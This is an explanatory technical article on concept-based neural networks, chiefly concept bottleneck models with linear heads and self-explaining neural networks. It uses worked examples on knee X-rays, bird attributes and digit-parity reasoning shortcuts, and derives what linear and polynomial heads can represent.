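# Linear Concept Bottleneck Models and Self-Explaining Neural Networks as Baselines for Concept-Based Explanation

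## Predicting through concepts

A concept-based model is a neural network that predicts in two steps. It first computes the values of a set of concepts from an input such as an image. Concepts are properties that a person could name, such as a bone spur on an X-ray or a black wing on a bird. The model then computes the label, the answer the user wants, from those values alone. The concepts are supposed to have names, so their values can also serve as an explanation of the prediction, unlike the many unnamed quantities that an ordinary neural network computes between input and label.

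Training often rewards only correct labels, so a model can learn to predict them through concepts that do not mean what they appear to mean, or through a rule that nobody would endorse. To study how often this happens and how serious it is, researchers use two fairly simple designs as baselines, the concept bottleneck model with a linear inference layer (CBNM) and the self-explaining neural network (SENN).

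*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) trained a model of this kind on knee X-rays. The label is a four-level grade of osteoarthritis severity, which radiologists assign based on findings such as a narrowed joint space, bone spurs and calcification. The model's concept extractor, an image-recognition network, turns the X-ray into ten numbers, one per finding. Its inference layer, which many papers call the head, turns those numbers into a grade. The prediction is $f(g(x))$, where $x$ is the X-ray, $g$ the extractor and $f$ the inference layer, so the grade depends on the X-ray only through the ten numbers.

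Unlike an ordinary network, such a model lets a radiologist look at the ten numbers and see whether it detected a narrow joint space. If the "bone spur" turns out to be an artefact of the image, she can correct that number, run the inference layer again and get a new grade. The same edit shows whether the model would still have predicted severe arthritis without the bone spur. Koh and colleagues stress that this result describes the model, not the knee. It also means little if the number labelled "bone spur" tracks something else. They propose to check this by comparing predicted with true concepts on images held back from training, which requires images with labelled concepts.

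### Built-in explanations and fitted ones

The older approach, post-hoc explanation, fits an explanation to a network that has already been trained. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) surveys post-hoc methods that use concepts, including the concept activation vector. To find the vector for "stripes", a researcher runs images with and without stripes through the network and records one layer's activations, the numbers that layer computes. She then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary represents "stripes". If moving an image's activations in that direction raises the network's score for "zebra", stripes count in favour of zebra.

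This method has the advantage of working on an existing network without retraining it. But the classifier is not part of the original network. Lee and colleagues report a known objection to probing, a closely related method, that the classifier may detect a mere correlation in the activations even though the network does not use the concept.

The network may also not have learned the concept. Koh and colleagues used linear classifiers to read bird attributes from an ordinary network and got 9.3% of them wrong, compared with 3.1 to 3.4% for their bottleneck models. The comparison slightly favors the bottleneck models, since only they had trained on the attributes. Still, it shows that a network can classify birds well without representing the attributes in an easily readable form.

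*A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun et al., 2025) uses the term "self-interpretable" for networks that produce the explanation in the same pass as the prediction. Other papers use the terms "ante-hoc", "inherently interpretable" or "explainable-by-design" for the same networks. Concept-based models are one kind. They mostly avoid the problem of concepts that appear in the explanation but play no part in the prediction, because they compute the label from the concept values and an inspector can trace how each value contributed.

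A concept may still not mean what its name suggests. *GlanceNets* (2022) points out that concept-based models are only as interpretable as their concepts. If the "bone spur" number actually responds to the X-ray machine's exposure setting, for example, the explanation describes the model's arithmetic correctly but is wrong about the knee.

### Where the concepts come from

The most direct way to get concept labels is from people, but these labels are expensive and can still need correcting. For the knee X-rays, radiologists had already assessed the ten findings. For a second task, telling 200 bird species apart, Koh and colleagues used a public collection of 11,788 photographs with 112 yes-or-no attributes each, or about 1.3 million annotations. Because those annotations were noisy, the team replaced them with a majority vote within each species. For example, if more than half of the crows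 in the data were labeled as having black wings, every crow was given that label.

Foundation models, large networks trained on broad data for general use, can supply concept labels more cheaply than human annotators. In the recipes that Lee and colleagues describe, a language model such as GPT-3 can list concepts relevant to the task. CLIP, a model that places images and phrases in a common space, then measures how close each photograph is to each phrase, and that closeness becomes the concept value. No person labels the images or checks the resulting labels. In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) call such annotations potentially unreliable and warn that wrong ones may carry the foundation model's biases into the new model.

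The third option is to supply no concept labels and let the model discover the concepts during training. The developer fixes the number of concepts and how many values each can take. The model then learns the concepts by learning to predict the task labels, sometimes with an extra requirement, such as that a second network can reconstruct the image from the concepts. The resulting concepts have no names until somebody compares them with annotated data and finds the best match for each, a step called alignment. The comparison by Bortolotti and colleagues, which supplies much of the evidence on the two baselines, mainly studies this setting.

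### Scores, probabilities and training

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score, or logit, for each possible answer. Logits can be any real numbers, positive or negative, and only their differences matter. To turn them into probabilities, the network applies the softmax function, which raises $e$ to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

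Softmax turns logits of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. For a yes-or-no concept, a single logit $z$ is enough. The sigmoid function $1/(1+e^{-z})$, which is softmax with the other logit held at zero, gives the probability of "yes". A concept extractor can use softmax to output a probability for each of the ten possible values of a handwritten digit, rather than a single value.

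Training then uses maximum likelihood, which means choosing the network's weights to make the correct labels of the training examples as probable as possible. In practice, training maximises the average logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. A correct label with probability 0.9 contributes about −0.1 and one with probability 0.1 contributes about −2.3, so confident mistakes lower the average sharply. Gradient descent, the standard procedure, adjusts all the weights in small steps in the direction that increases the average.

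If concept labels exist, the developer can add a term to the training objective that scores the concepts. Otherwise, the objective scores only the task label predictions, so any two models that give the same label probabilities on the training data score equally well, regardless of their concepts.

### Two digits and the parity of their sum

A small task, which Bortolotti and colleagues call MNIST-SumParity, illustrates the consequence. The input is a pair of handwritten digit images from MNIST, a standard collection, and the label is 1 if the sum of the digits is odd and 0 if it is even. The ground-truth concepts, which generated the input, are the two digits. The knowledge, meaning the true rule from concepts to label, is "the sum is odd".

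A neuro-symbolic model, which reasons over predicted concepts with logical rules, can be given this rule instead of having to learn it. The best-known system for this is probably DeepProbLog, a programming language that combines neural networks with probabilistic logic. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) explains that DeepProbLog computes the probability of a label by adding the probabilities of all concept combinations that agree with that label under the rule. Say the extractor gives the first image a probability of 0.8 of being a 7 and 0.2 of being a 2, and the second image 0.9 of being a 4 and 0.1 of being a 9. The pairs with an odd sum are 7 and 4, with probability 0.72, and 2 and 9, with probability 0.02, so DeepProbLog gives "odd" a probability of 0.74. The rule has no adjustable weights, so training changes only the extractor.

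An extractor trained this way may learn to read digits, but it can also get every label right without doing so. Suppose it outputs 1 for every odd digit and 0 for every even digit. For a 7 and a 2, it outputs 1 and 0, whose sum is odd, as is 7 + 2. For a 7 and a 5, it outputs 1 and 1, whose sum is even, as is 7 + 5. Whether a sum is odd depends only on whether each of its terms is odd, so this extractor leads to the right label for all hundred possible pairs of digits. It names both digits correctly for only four of them, the pairs made up of zeros and ones.

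Informally, this is a reasoning shortcut, in which the model predicts the right labels using the right rule but the wrong concepts. The digit reader and the parity reader have the same likelihood, so training does not favor the digit reader, and more data of the same kind would not change that. The user can detect the shortcut only by inspecting the concepts or using them for another task. For example, a program that adds numbers using the parity reader would compute 7 + 2 as 1.

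This is harmless enough with handwritten digits. Marconato and colleagues give a version with a self-driving car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. An extractor that outputs "red light" for both still makes the car stop correctly every time. But suppose the rule changes in emergencies, so that the car may proceed as long as no pedestrian is on the street. When a pedestrian is there, the extractor outputs "red light" and no pedestrian, so the car doesn't stop.

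A model that must also learn the rule can go wrong in more ways. For example, an extractor might output 7 for every even digit and 3 for every odd one. DeepProbLog could not get the labels right with this extractor, because 7 and 3 are both odd and the true rule would give "even" for every input. A model with a trainable inference layer could learn to answer "odd" whenever the two concepts differ, and it would then get every label right with wrong concepts and a wrong rule. Bortolotti and colleagues call failures in this wider setting joint reasoning shortcuts.

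### The baselines and their names

CBNM and SENN both learn the concepts and the rule together. They differ in the inference layer, where CBNM applies the same concept weights to every input and SENN computes new weights, called relevance scores, for each one. Bortolotti and colleagues use both as baselines, which are plain, well-understood models to compare with more elaborate systems. DeepProbLog is the only model in that comparison that starts with the true rule, which makes it a useful reference. If DeepProbLog finds the right concepts and CBNM does not, having to learn the rule is a plausible cause. If both get the concepts wrong, the rule alone was not enough to determine them, as can happen with the parity reader.

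Papers use the abbreviation CBM for two things. Bortolotti and colleagues and *GlanceNets* use it for any concept-based model, and use CBNM for the concept bottleneck model in particular. Lee and colleagues use CBM for the bottleneck model alone, as does *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025), despite its title. It is safest to write "concept-based model" for the family and CBNM for the bottleneck model, and to avoid CBM. The letters in formulas also vary between papers. Koh and colleagues use $f$ for the inference layer, while Bortolotti and colleagues use it for the concept extractor.

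The models that share this name also differ in how they are trained. Koh and colleagues define a concept bottleneck model by its training on concept labels, which tie the "bone spur" number to bone spurs. The CBNM in the 2025 experiments has the same two-part structure but is trained without concept labels, unless the experiment is about supervision. Its failures are therefore not necessarily failures of the model Koh and colleagues proposed.

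## The concept bottleneck model with a linear inference layer

Koh and colleagues turn an ordinary image classifier into a concept bottleneck model with two changes. They resize one of its layers to have one unit per concept, and they add a loss term that trains each unit to predict its concept. The network up to that layer is the concept extractor, and the rest is the head. Training requires images with both concept labels and a task label, but the trained model takes only an image as input.

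### Training the two parts

Training minimises two losses. The label loss $L_Y$ measures the error in the predicted label, and the concept loss $L_C$ measures the error in the predicted concepts. Koh and colleagues use squared error for the knee X-rays, where the grade and the findings are numbers on a scale. For the birds they use cross-entropy, which is the negative log-likelihood.

The simplest option is to train the two parts separately. In independent training, the extractor learns to predict concepts from images, and the head learns to predict labels from the true concepts:

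$$\hat g = \arg\min_g \sum_i L_C\big(g(x_i), c_i\big), \qquad \hat f = \arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(c_i), y_i\big)$$

The head then receives predicted concepts for the first time when the finished model runs on a new image. Sequential training avoids this mismatch. It trains the extractor in the same way, leaves it fixed, and trains the head on the extractor's predictions, so that $f(\hat g(x_i))$ takes the place of $f(c_i)$. Joint training adjusts both parts at once to minimise

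$$\sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)), y_i\big) + \lambda\, L_C\big(g(x_i), c_i\big) \Big]$$

The developer chooses the positive number $\lambda$, which sets how heavily training penalizes concept errors. As $\lambda$ shrinks to zero, the model becomes an ordinary network that ignores the concept labels. As $\lambda$ grows, joint training approaches sequential training.

If the extractor often misses bone spurs, a head trained on the radiologists' own findings will give bone spurs too much weight, because it relies on them as heavily as the radiologists' grades do. A sequentially trained head can learn to give them less weight. Joint training can also change the extractor, moving the "bone spur" number towards whatever predicts the grade best. That may improve the predicted grade, but it makes the number a less reliable measure of bone spurs.

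### Accuracy on knees and birds

Of the two main applications, only the bird model used a linear head, a single layer that computes a weighted sum of the 112 attributes for each of the 200 species. The knee model's head is a small three-layer network with 50 units in each of its first two layers, so the model is not a CBNM in the strict sense, except in one follow-up experiment on corrections.

The table gives the errors Koh and colleagues measured on held-out images. Knee errors are root mean square errors. The grade runs from 0 to 3. The team rescaled each finding to a common spread, so an error of 0.53 on the findings is about half a standard deviation. The last row shows an ordinary network trained without concepts, and its concept errors come from linear classifiers or regressions fitted to its activations after training.

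| Training | Knee grade | Knee findings | Bird species | Bird attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 0.680 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

On the knee X-rays, the bottleneck did not raise the error, and two of the three versions did slightly better than the ordinary network. The sequential model also needed only about a quarter of the training data to match the ordinary network. On the bird images, the bottleneck raised the error by 2.4 percentage points with joint training and by almost 7 with the other two methods. Koh and colleagues also trained a SENN on the knee X-rays without concept labels and fitted linear regressions to its concepts. Their error on the ten findings was 0.676, about the same as for the ordinary network, so an architecture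 designed for interpretability was not enough to make the network learn the radiologists' concepts.

The concept labels in both datasets make the results a little hard to interpret. The study that collected the X-rays assessed most findings only in participants who had arthritis in at least one knee at some point. Koh and colleagues, following earlier work, entered zero for everybody else, so some zeros stand for findings that nobody assessed. They also dropped eight rare findings, including cysts and calcium deposits in the cartilage, because the extractor could not learn them from so few examples and including them made the grade predictions worse. In the bird dataset, the majority vote gives every training photograph of a species the same attributes, so an independently trained head is trained on at most 200 different inputs, one per species.

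The bird model did have one clear advantage over the ordinary network, which was that it made fewer errors when the backgrounds changed. Koh and colleagues cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted each species onto its own kind of background, then changed the pairing for the test, so a species that always appeared against the sky in training might appear on grass. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the test birds, and the bottleneck models misclassified 48.2% to 49.6%. The team think this is because many species share an attribute such as a black wing, so the extractor learns it from many backgrounds and is less likely to associate it with one of them. They do not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to give the same protection.

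### Correcting concepts after training

Koh and colleagues simulated a radiologist's corrections to measure how much such corrections could help. For each test X-ray, a program replaced a predicted finding with the value recorded in the dataset and ran the head again. It corrected the findings in a fixed order, beginning with the one whose correction had helped most on separate validation images. Correcting two findings reduced the error in the grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

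Independent training gave a slightly higher error than the other methods before any correction, but the lowest error once the program had corrected all ten findings, likely because only the independent head had trained on true findings. Corrections can also increase the error. When the team set $\lambda$ to 0.01 on the knee task, so that the concept labels had little effect on training, entering the true findings made the predicted grades slightly less accurate. The head had learned from values that no longer tracked the findings closely, so the true values did not fit what it had learned.

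In a follow-up, Koh and colleagues replaced the three-layer head of the knee model with a single linear layer, which is easier to read. Accuracy before correction stayed about the same, but corrections helped less, and the researchers say they do not know why. One possible but unconfirmed reason is that correcting a finding by a given amount changes a linear head's output by the same amount in every knee, whatever the other nine findings are. The three-layer head can let the effect of a bone spur depend on how narrow the joint space is.

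Corrections are more awkward for the birds because, in the sequential and joint models, the extractor passes raw logits to the head rather than probabilities, and a person who sees a black wing has no natural logit to enter. The program therefore used the 95th percentile of that attribute's training logits for "yes" and the 5th for "no". It also corrected related attributes together, such as all the wing colours, assuming that a person who can see the wing will name its colour. Accuracy improved substantially, but only after several groups had been corrected, partly because the program chose them in random order. The result is probably optimistic, since the simulated expert never makes a mistake and the corrections assume that all birds of a species look alike.

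Koh and colleagues then trained a joint model that passes probabilities to the head. Corrections worked better on this model and were easier to make, but its error before correction rose from 19.9% to 22.4%. They suspect that the sigmoid makes training harder because it squeezes large differences between logits into small differences between probabilities.

### Reading the weights

A linear head has one weight $w_{y,j}$ for every label $y$ and concept $j$. It multiplies each concept value $\hat c_j$ by the weight, adds up the products for each label and applies softmax:

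$$p(y \mid \hat c) = \frac{\exp\big(\sum_j w_{y,j}\,\hat c_j\big)}{\sum_{y'} \exp\big(\sum_j w_{y',j}\,\hat c_j\big)}$$

Many implementations also add a constant for each label, but the following example leaves it out. Suppose there are two labels, A and B, and the extractor gives three concepts the probabilities 0.9, 0.2 and 0.7.

| Concept | Value | Weight for A | Weight for B | Adds to A | Adds to B | A minus B |
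|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 2 | −1 | 1.80 | −0.90 | 2.70 |
| 2 | 0.2 | −1 | 1 | −0.20 | 0.20 | −0.40 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.70 | −0.35 |
| Total | | | | 1.95 | 0.00 | 1.95 |

The logits are 1.95 for A and 0 for B, so A gets a probability of $1/(1+e^{-1.95})$, or 0.875. The first concept is the main reason. If a user sets it to 0, the logits become 0.15 and 0.9, and the probability of A falls to 0.32. The user can calculate this from the table without running the model again, because removing the concept lowers the difference between the logits by 2.70, from 1.95 to −0.75.

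The third concept counts against A even though its weight for A is positive, because it adds 0.35 to A's logit and 0.70 to B's. If the user sets it to 0, the probability of A rises from 0.875 to 0.909.

Softmax depends only on differences between logits, so only the differences between the labels' weights affect the probabilities. Adding 10 to the first concept's weight for both labels would raise both logits by 9 and leave every probability unchanged, although a chart of A's weights would look different. An explanation that lists the weights for only one label is therefore incomplete without a specified label for comparison, as in "why A and not B?".

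With many labels, there is an exact test for whether a concept helps. The derivative of softmax is

$$\frac{\partial p_A}{\partial \hat c_j} = p_A \Big( w_{A,j} - \sum_y p_y\, w_{y,j} \Big)$$

so raising a concept makes A more likely only if the concept's weight for A exceeds its average weight over all labels, with each label counted according to its current probability. In the example, the average for the third concept is $0.875 \times 0.5 + 0.125 \times 1$, or about 0.56, which is above A's weight of 0.5. The average depends on the current probabilities, so among 200 species the same attribute can count for a crow in one photograph and against it in another, even though no weight has changed.

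The contributions also depend on whether the extractor passes probabilities or logits to the head. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), which builds on the independent and joint methods, passes probabilities in its joint model. A concept that is almost certainly absent contributes almost nothing as a probability but a lot as a logit. The second concept's probability of 0.2 corresponds to a logit of −1.39. Multiplying this by the weight difference of −2 gives a contribution of +2.77. The concept counted slightly against A as a probability, but it counts strongly for A as a logit because its absence is evidence. A real model would learn different weights for logits, but the reader of an explanation still has to know whether the weights multiply probabilities or logits.

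*A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) compares three other conventions. A soft model passes the probabilities to the head, as in the example. A hard model first rounds each one to 0 or 1, which would turn the example into (1, 0, 1) and give A a probability of 0.924. A sampled model draws yes-or-no values at random from the probabilities, runs the head on each draw and averages the predictions. With many independent draws, A would get about 0.824. Rounding reduces accuracy somewhat, but it stops the head from using small differences in the probabilities that are unrelated to the named concept.

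### What the 2025 comparison changed

Bortolotti and colleagues train the CBNM without concept labels in most of their experiments, which amounts to setting $\lambda$ to zero in the joint objective above. Koh and colleagues also trained such a model, with a layer of the same width, but used it as the ordinary network baseline for their bottleneck models. The last row of the first table is therefore closer to the 2025 CBNM than the three rows above it are.

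In the February 2025 version of the later paper, Bortolotti and colleagues add a small entropy term to the objective because they found it helped the model fit the data when it had few or no concept labels. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its predictions over the available values. For a concept with $m$ possible values, they divide the entropy by its maximum, $\log m$, and penalise the model by one minus the result. An extractor that uses all ten digits equally often has a penalty of zero. The parity reader, which outputs only 0 and 1, has a normalised entropy of $\log 2 / \log 10$, or 0.30, so its penalty is 0.70. The term therefore discourages solutions that use only a few values, but it does not tie any value to the right digit. An extractor that outputs 8 for every 3 and 3 for every 8 can still have a penalty of zero.

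In the experiments that supply concept labels, the model trains first on the concepts alone and then on the concepts and task labels together. Bortolotti and colleagues call this a sequential approach and cite the 2020 paper. But sequential training in that paper keeps the extractor fixed in the second stage, so their schedule is joint training after an initial stage on concepts alone.

The largest change concerns the head. For Clevr, a set of computer-generated scenes with simple objects, the CBNM has an ordinary linear layer. For the two digit tasks, predicting the sum of two digits and predicting whether it is odd, Bortolotti and colleagues write that such a layer is "not expressive enough". They replace it with a second-degree polynomial layer, which has one weight for each pair of digits and each label. If the extractor gives the first image the probability $p_a$ of being digit $a$ and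 the second image the probability $q_b$ of being digit $b$, the logit for label $y$ is

$$z_y = \sum_{a=0}^{9} \sum_{b=0}^{9} W_{(a,b),y}\; p_a\, q_b$$

For comparison, a plain linear layer would have one weight per digit, position and label, with

$$z_y = k_y + \sum_{a=0}^{9} u_{a,y}\, p_a + \sum_{b=0}^{9} v_{b,y}\, q_b$$

where $k_y$ is a constant. Whether the plain layer is expressive enough depends on the task.

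### Parity is out of reach for a plain linear layer

Suppose that the extractor reads both digits correctly and with certainty. The head answers "odd" if the logit for "odd" exceeds the logit for "even". Call the difference between them $D(a,b)$. In a plain linear layer, it is a sum of one number that depends on the first digit, one that depends on the second and a constant:

$$D(a,b) = r_a + s_b + k$$

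The digits 0 and 1 are enough to show the problem. Since 0 + 0 and 1 + 1 are even, $D(0,0)$ and $D(1,1)$ must be negative. Since 0 + 1 and 1 + 0 are odd, $D(0,1)$ and $D(1,0)$ must be positive. But

$$D(0,0) + D(1,1) = r_0 + r_1 + s_0 + s_1 + 2k = D(0,1) + D(1,0)$$

The left side is negative and the right side is positive, so no choice of weights works.

The same argument limits accuracy. The hundred pairs of digits divide into 25 groups of four, each formed by combining one even and one odd digit in the first position with one even and one odd digit in the second. The head must get at least one pair in every group wrong, so it can get at most 75 of the 100 pairs right. It can reach 75 by answering "even" only when both digits are even.

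A more powerful extractor would not help as long as it processes the two images separately, as all the models in the 2025 comparison do. Whatever it outputs, the plain layer still adds a number from the first image to a number from the second, which leads to the same contradiction. An extractor that processed both images together could compute the parity itself and pass it on as a "concept", but then the head would only have to copy it. Bortolotti and colleagues are therefore right that they needed a different layer for this task.

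### Addition is not

Addition is different. The following derivation has no published source behind it, but it is short enough to check by hand. There are 19 possible sums, from 0 to 18. Give each possible sum $y$ the logit

$$z_y = 2y(a+b) - y^2$$

This is a plain linear layer, because the logit is $2ya$ from the first digit plus $2yb$ from the second plus the constant $-y^2$. It also gives the right answer for every pair, as the following rearrangement shows:

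$$z_y = (a+b)^2 - (a+b-y)^2$$

The first term is the same for all 19 labels, so it doesn't affect the softmax. The second is zero when $y$ is the correct sum and lowers the logit for every other $y$. For the digits 3 and 4, the logit is 49 for the label 7 and 48 for 6 and 8. This margin of 1 gives 7 a probability of only 0.56, but multiplying all the weights by 10 widens the margin to 10 and raises the probability above 0.999. Even without the constants, the layer could produce the same logits by including $-y^2/2$ in the weights of each digit.

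The claim that a linear layer is not expressive enough is therefore wrong for addition. Suitable weights exist, but the layer may still have been hard to train because gradient descent has to find them while also training an extractor that starts out unable to read digits.

Uncertain digits could plausibly cause problems for the linear layer. Suppose the first image looks equally like a 1 and a 7, and the second is clearly a 4. The sum must be 5 or 11. With the weights above, the linear layer's output depends only on the average of the possible digits, which is 4 for the first image, so the layer gives its highest probability to 8. A second-degree layer with a weight of 10 for each pair's correct sum and 0 for every other label gives 5 and 11 a probability of about 0.47 each. Every digit is uncertain at the start of training, so this difference could matter a lot, but an experiment would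 have to confirm it.

The same averaging allows a solution in which the extractor uses only the digits 0 and 9. For every 3, it could assign probability one third to 9 and two thirds to 0. For every 4, it could assign four ninths to 9 and five ninths to 0, and so on for the other digits. The averages would still be 3 and 4, and the head would still output 7, although the extractor had identified neither digit. This is leakage, because the head uses information in the probabilities that has nothing to do with the digits they refer to. A second-degree layer also permits this solution, because it can use $2y(a+b)-y^2$ as its weight for each pair. The entropy term discourages it, because an extractor that uses only 0 and 9 incurs about the same penalty as the parity reader.

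The construction also explains why a linear head can classify 200 bird species. Each species $y$ has a list $c_y$ of its 112 attributes, written as zeros and ones. Let its logit be $2\,c \cdot c_y - \lVert c_y \rVert^2$, where $c$ is the list for the photograph. By the same rearrangement, the highest logit goes to the species whose list differs from the photograph's in the fewest places. As long as no two species have the same list, a linear head can therefore classify every correctly described bird. Parity is hard for such a head because the two digits interact, and the number of labels has little to do with it. A 1 in the first position makes "odd" more likely if the second digit is even and less likely if the second digit is odd.

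### What remains of "linear" with a table of pairs

The second-degree layer is still linear in the sense that it computes a weighted sum, but over the probabilities of the hundred digit pairs instead of the twenty digit probabilities. When the extractor is certain of both digits, one pair has probability 1 and the rest have probability 0, so the logits are the weights stored for that pair. The layer then acts as a table with one row per pair, with 200 weights in total for parity and 1,900 for addition. The theoretical part of the 2025 paper describes the CBNM in general this way, with one weight per label for each complete combination of concept values.

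Such a table can represent any rule from two digits to a label. For a yes-or-no label alone there are $2^{100}$ rules, or about $10^{30}$, and the table favours none of them. It can only approach a strict rule, because softmax never gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1. Bortolotti and colleagues show that if the weight for one label exceeds the weight for every other label by at least $\log M$, that label has a probability of at least $1/(1+(n-1)/M)$, where $n$ is the number of labels. For the 19 sums and a gap of 6.9, $M$ is about 1,000 and the lower bound is 0.98.

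The table also handles uncertainty differently from DeepProbLog. In the earlier example, DeepProbLog gave "odd" a probability of 0.74, the total for all pairs with an odd sum. For the same digit probabilities, a table with a weight of 5 for the correct label of each pair and 0 for the other gives logits of 3.7 and 1.3, which softmax turns into a probability of 0.92 for "odd". With weights of 10 instead of 5, it would be 0.99. Because the CBNM averages the logits before it applies softmax, large weights can push a label's probability close to 1 even when the extractor's digit predictions are uncertain.

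More importantly, the explanation differs from the one in the three-concept example, where a user could say how much each concept contributed and work out what would happen without it. For a 7 and a 2, the table offers only the weight for the pair (7, 2), which can't be divided between the two digits. If the user corrects the 7 to a 1, the head looks up a different row, and the user can't predict its weight from the old row. To find out whether the head has learned "the sum is odd", the user has to inspect all hundred rows. The correct rule appears as a chequerboard if the rows are in digit order and the concepts have the right names, but the pattern can be hard to recognise if the names are wrong.

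A table also has to learn each row separately, so it has no basis for predicting the result of a pair that is missing from the training data. A plain linear layer trained on 7 and 2 in other pairs has weights for both and will apply them when the two first appear together, though the result may be wrong. The number of rows in a table also grows quickly with the number of concepts. In the Clevr scenes, each object has 96 possible combinations of shape, colour, material and size, so a complete table for scenes with two to four objects would have about 86 million rows. Bortolotti and colleagues avoid this by predicting the properties of each object first and combining them in a second step.

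## The self-explaining neural network

A SENN keeps the weighted sum of a linear head but computes new weights for every input. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, derive this design by generalising a linear model one step at a time and checking at each step whether a person can still interpret it.

### From fixed weights to relevance scores

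"Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks" starts from linear regression, $f(x) = \sum_i \theta_i x_i + \theta_0$. The paper calls this model interpretable because the inputs are measurements with a known meaning, each coefficient gives the size and direction of one input's contribution, and the contributions simply add up.

The first step is to let the coefficients depend on the input, so that $f(x) = \theta(x)^\top x$, where a neural network computes $\theta(x)$. This model can fit almost any function, but that flexibility makes its coefficients hard to interpret. Any function of a single nonzero number fits the form if $\theta(x) = f(x)/x$. For $f(x) = x^2$, this gives $\theta(x) = x$, so the coefficient at $x = 3$ is 3. A reader who treats it as an ordinary coefficient expects $f$ to rise by 0.3 when $x$ rises by 0.1, but it rises by 0.61. Alvarez-Melis and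 Jaakkola concede that without further constraints the model is no more interpretable than any deep network. *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020), an overview of the field, makes the same point.

The second step replaces the raw inputs with concepts, because nobody understands an image pixel by pixel. The concepts can be totals over chosen groups of inputs, filters designed by experts, distances to stored examples or the outputs of a trained network. With $k$ concepts $h_1(x), \dots, h_k(x)$, the model becomes

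$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \theta_i(x)\, h_i(x)$$

The weight $\theta_i(x)$ is the relevance score of concept $i$ for the input $x$. The explanation of a prediction is the list of pairs $(h_i(x), \theta_i(x))$. With several labels, each concept has one score per label, and the explanation normally shows only the scores for the predicted label. It therefore leaves out the comparison between labels, just as a chart of a linear head's weights for one label does.

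A concept with a high relevance score can still contribute little to the output, because its contribution is the score multiplied by the concept's value. A score of 6 on a concept with the value 0.01 adds only 0.06. *Self-Explaining Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Resource Allocation* (2025), which applies a SENN to mobile network control, therefore reports both the relevance score and this product, which it calls the effect, for each input.

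The last step allows functions other than a plain sum to combine the products $z_i = \theta_i(x) h_i(x)$. The aggregator $g$ must be additively separable, meaning that it adds up a separate term for each $z_i$. It must also be monotone, with $\partial g / \partial z_i \geq 0$, so that a larger contribution from a concept never lowers the output. A sum with positive weights qualifies, but Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use the plain sum in all their experiments. Their definition of a self-explaining model also requires that the concepts be interpretable and few in number, and that the relevance scores be stable.

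The second-degree layer that Bortolotti and colleagues gave the CBNM for the digit tasks would fail the first condition because it multiplies the two digits' probabilities. A SENN can still predict the parity of a sum, because the relevance score for one digit can depend on the other digit. Suppose the first concept is +1 if the first digit is odd and −1 if it is even, and its relevance score is +6 if the second digit is even and −6 if it is odd. Their product is +6 for every odd sum and −6 for every even sum. For a 7 and a 2, the explanation is that the 7 being odd counts towards an odd sum, which is correct. But the second concept can have a relevance score of zero, even though replacing the 2 with a 3 would reverse the answer. The second digit affects the label only through the first digit's score, and the explanation does not show that.

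### The stability term

The stability condition is meant to let a reader treat $\theta(x)$ as a set of ordinary coefficients, at least for inputs close to $x$. Formally, for every input $x_0$ there must be a distance $\delta > 0$ and a number $L$ such that

$$\lVert \theta(x) - \theta(x_0) \rVert \le L\, \lVert h(x) - h(x_0) \rVert \quad \text{whenever} \quad \lVert x - x_0 \rVert < \delta$$

If two similar images have similar concept values, they must also have similar relevance scores. The condition limits how much the scores can change relative to the concepts rather than the pixels, because the model is supposed to be linear in its concepts. $L$ and $\delta$ can differ from input to input, since a single limit for all images would probably be too strict.

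Training can't check this inequality directly, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola replace it with a penalty. If the scores really were constant coefficients, a small change to the image would affect the output only by changing the concepts. By the chain rule, the gradient of the output with respect to the pixels would then be $\theta(x)^\top J_h(x)$, where the Jacobian $J_h(x)$ is the table of derivatives of every concept with respect to every pixel. The penalty is the distance between the actual gradient and this ideal one:

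$$\mathcal{L}_\theta = \big\lVert \nabla_x f(x) - \theta(x)^\top J_h(x) \big\rVert$$

For $f(x) = x^2$ at $x = 3$, with $x$ as the only concept, the actual gradient is 6 and the ideal one is 3, so the penalty is 3. A model with a constant coefficient has a penalty of zero.

When the aggregator is a plain sum, the product rule simplifies the penalty to

$$\mathcal{L}_\theta = \Big\lVert \sum_i h_i(x)\, \nabla_x \theta_i(x) \Big\rVert$$

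This form makes it easier to see that the penalty measures how fast the scores change, with each score's change weighted by its concept's value. These weighted changes can cancel. Suppose two concepts both have the value 0.5 across a group of nearly identical images, while their scores drift from 6 and 6 to 12 and 0. The output stays at 6 and the penalty stays at zero, yet the explanation has gone from two equally relevant concepts to one. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola call the penalty a proxy for the condition they want, and this example shows that it is a weaker condition.

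### Learned concepts and their prototypes

Ideally, experts would supply the concepts. When they don't, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola set three requirements for learned concepts. Fidelity means that the concepts preserve the relevant information in the input. Diversity means that a few non-overlapping concepts are enough to describe each input. Grounding means that a person can understand each concept immediately.

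For fidelity, they train the concept extractor as part of an autoencoder, in which a second network, the decoder, has to rebuild the input from the concept values. For diversity, they encourage sparsity, so that most concepts are inactive for any one input. The model learns its concepts, scores and decoder together by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_y\big(f(x), y\big) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_\theta(f) + \xi\, \mathcal{L}_h(x, \hat x)$$

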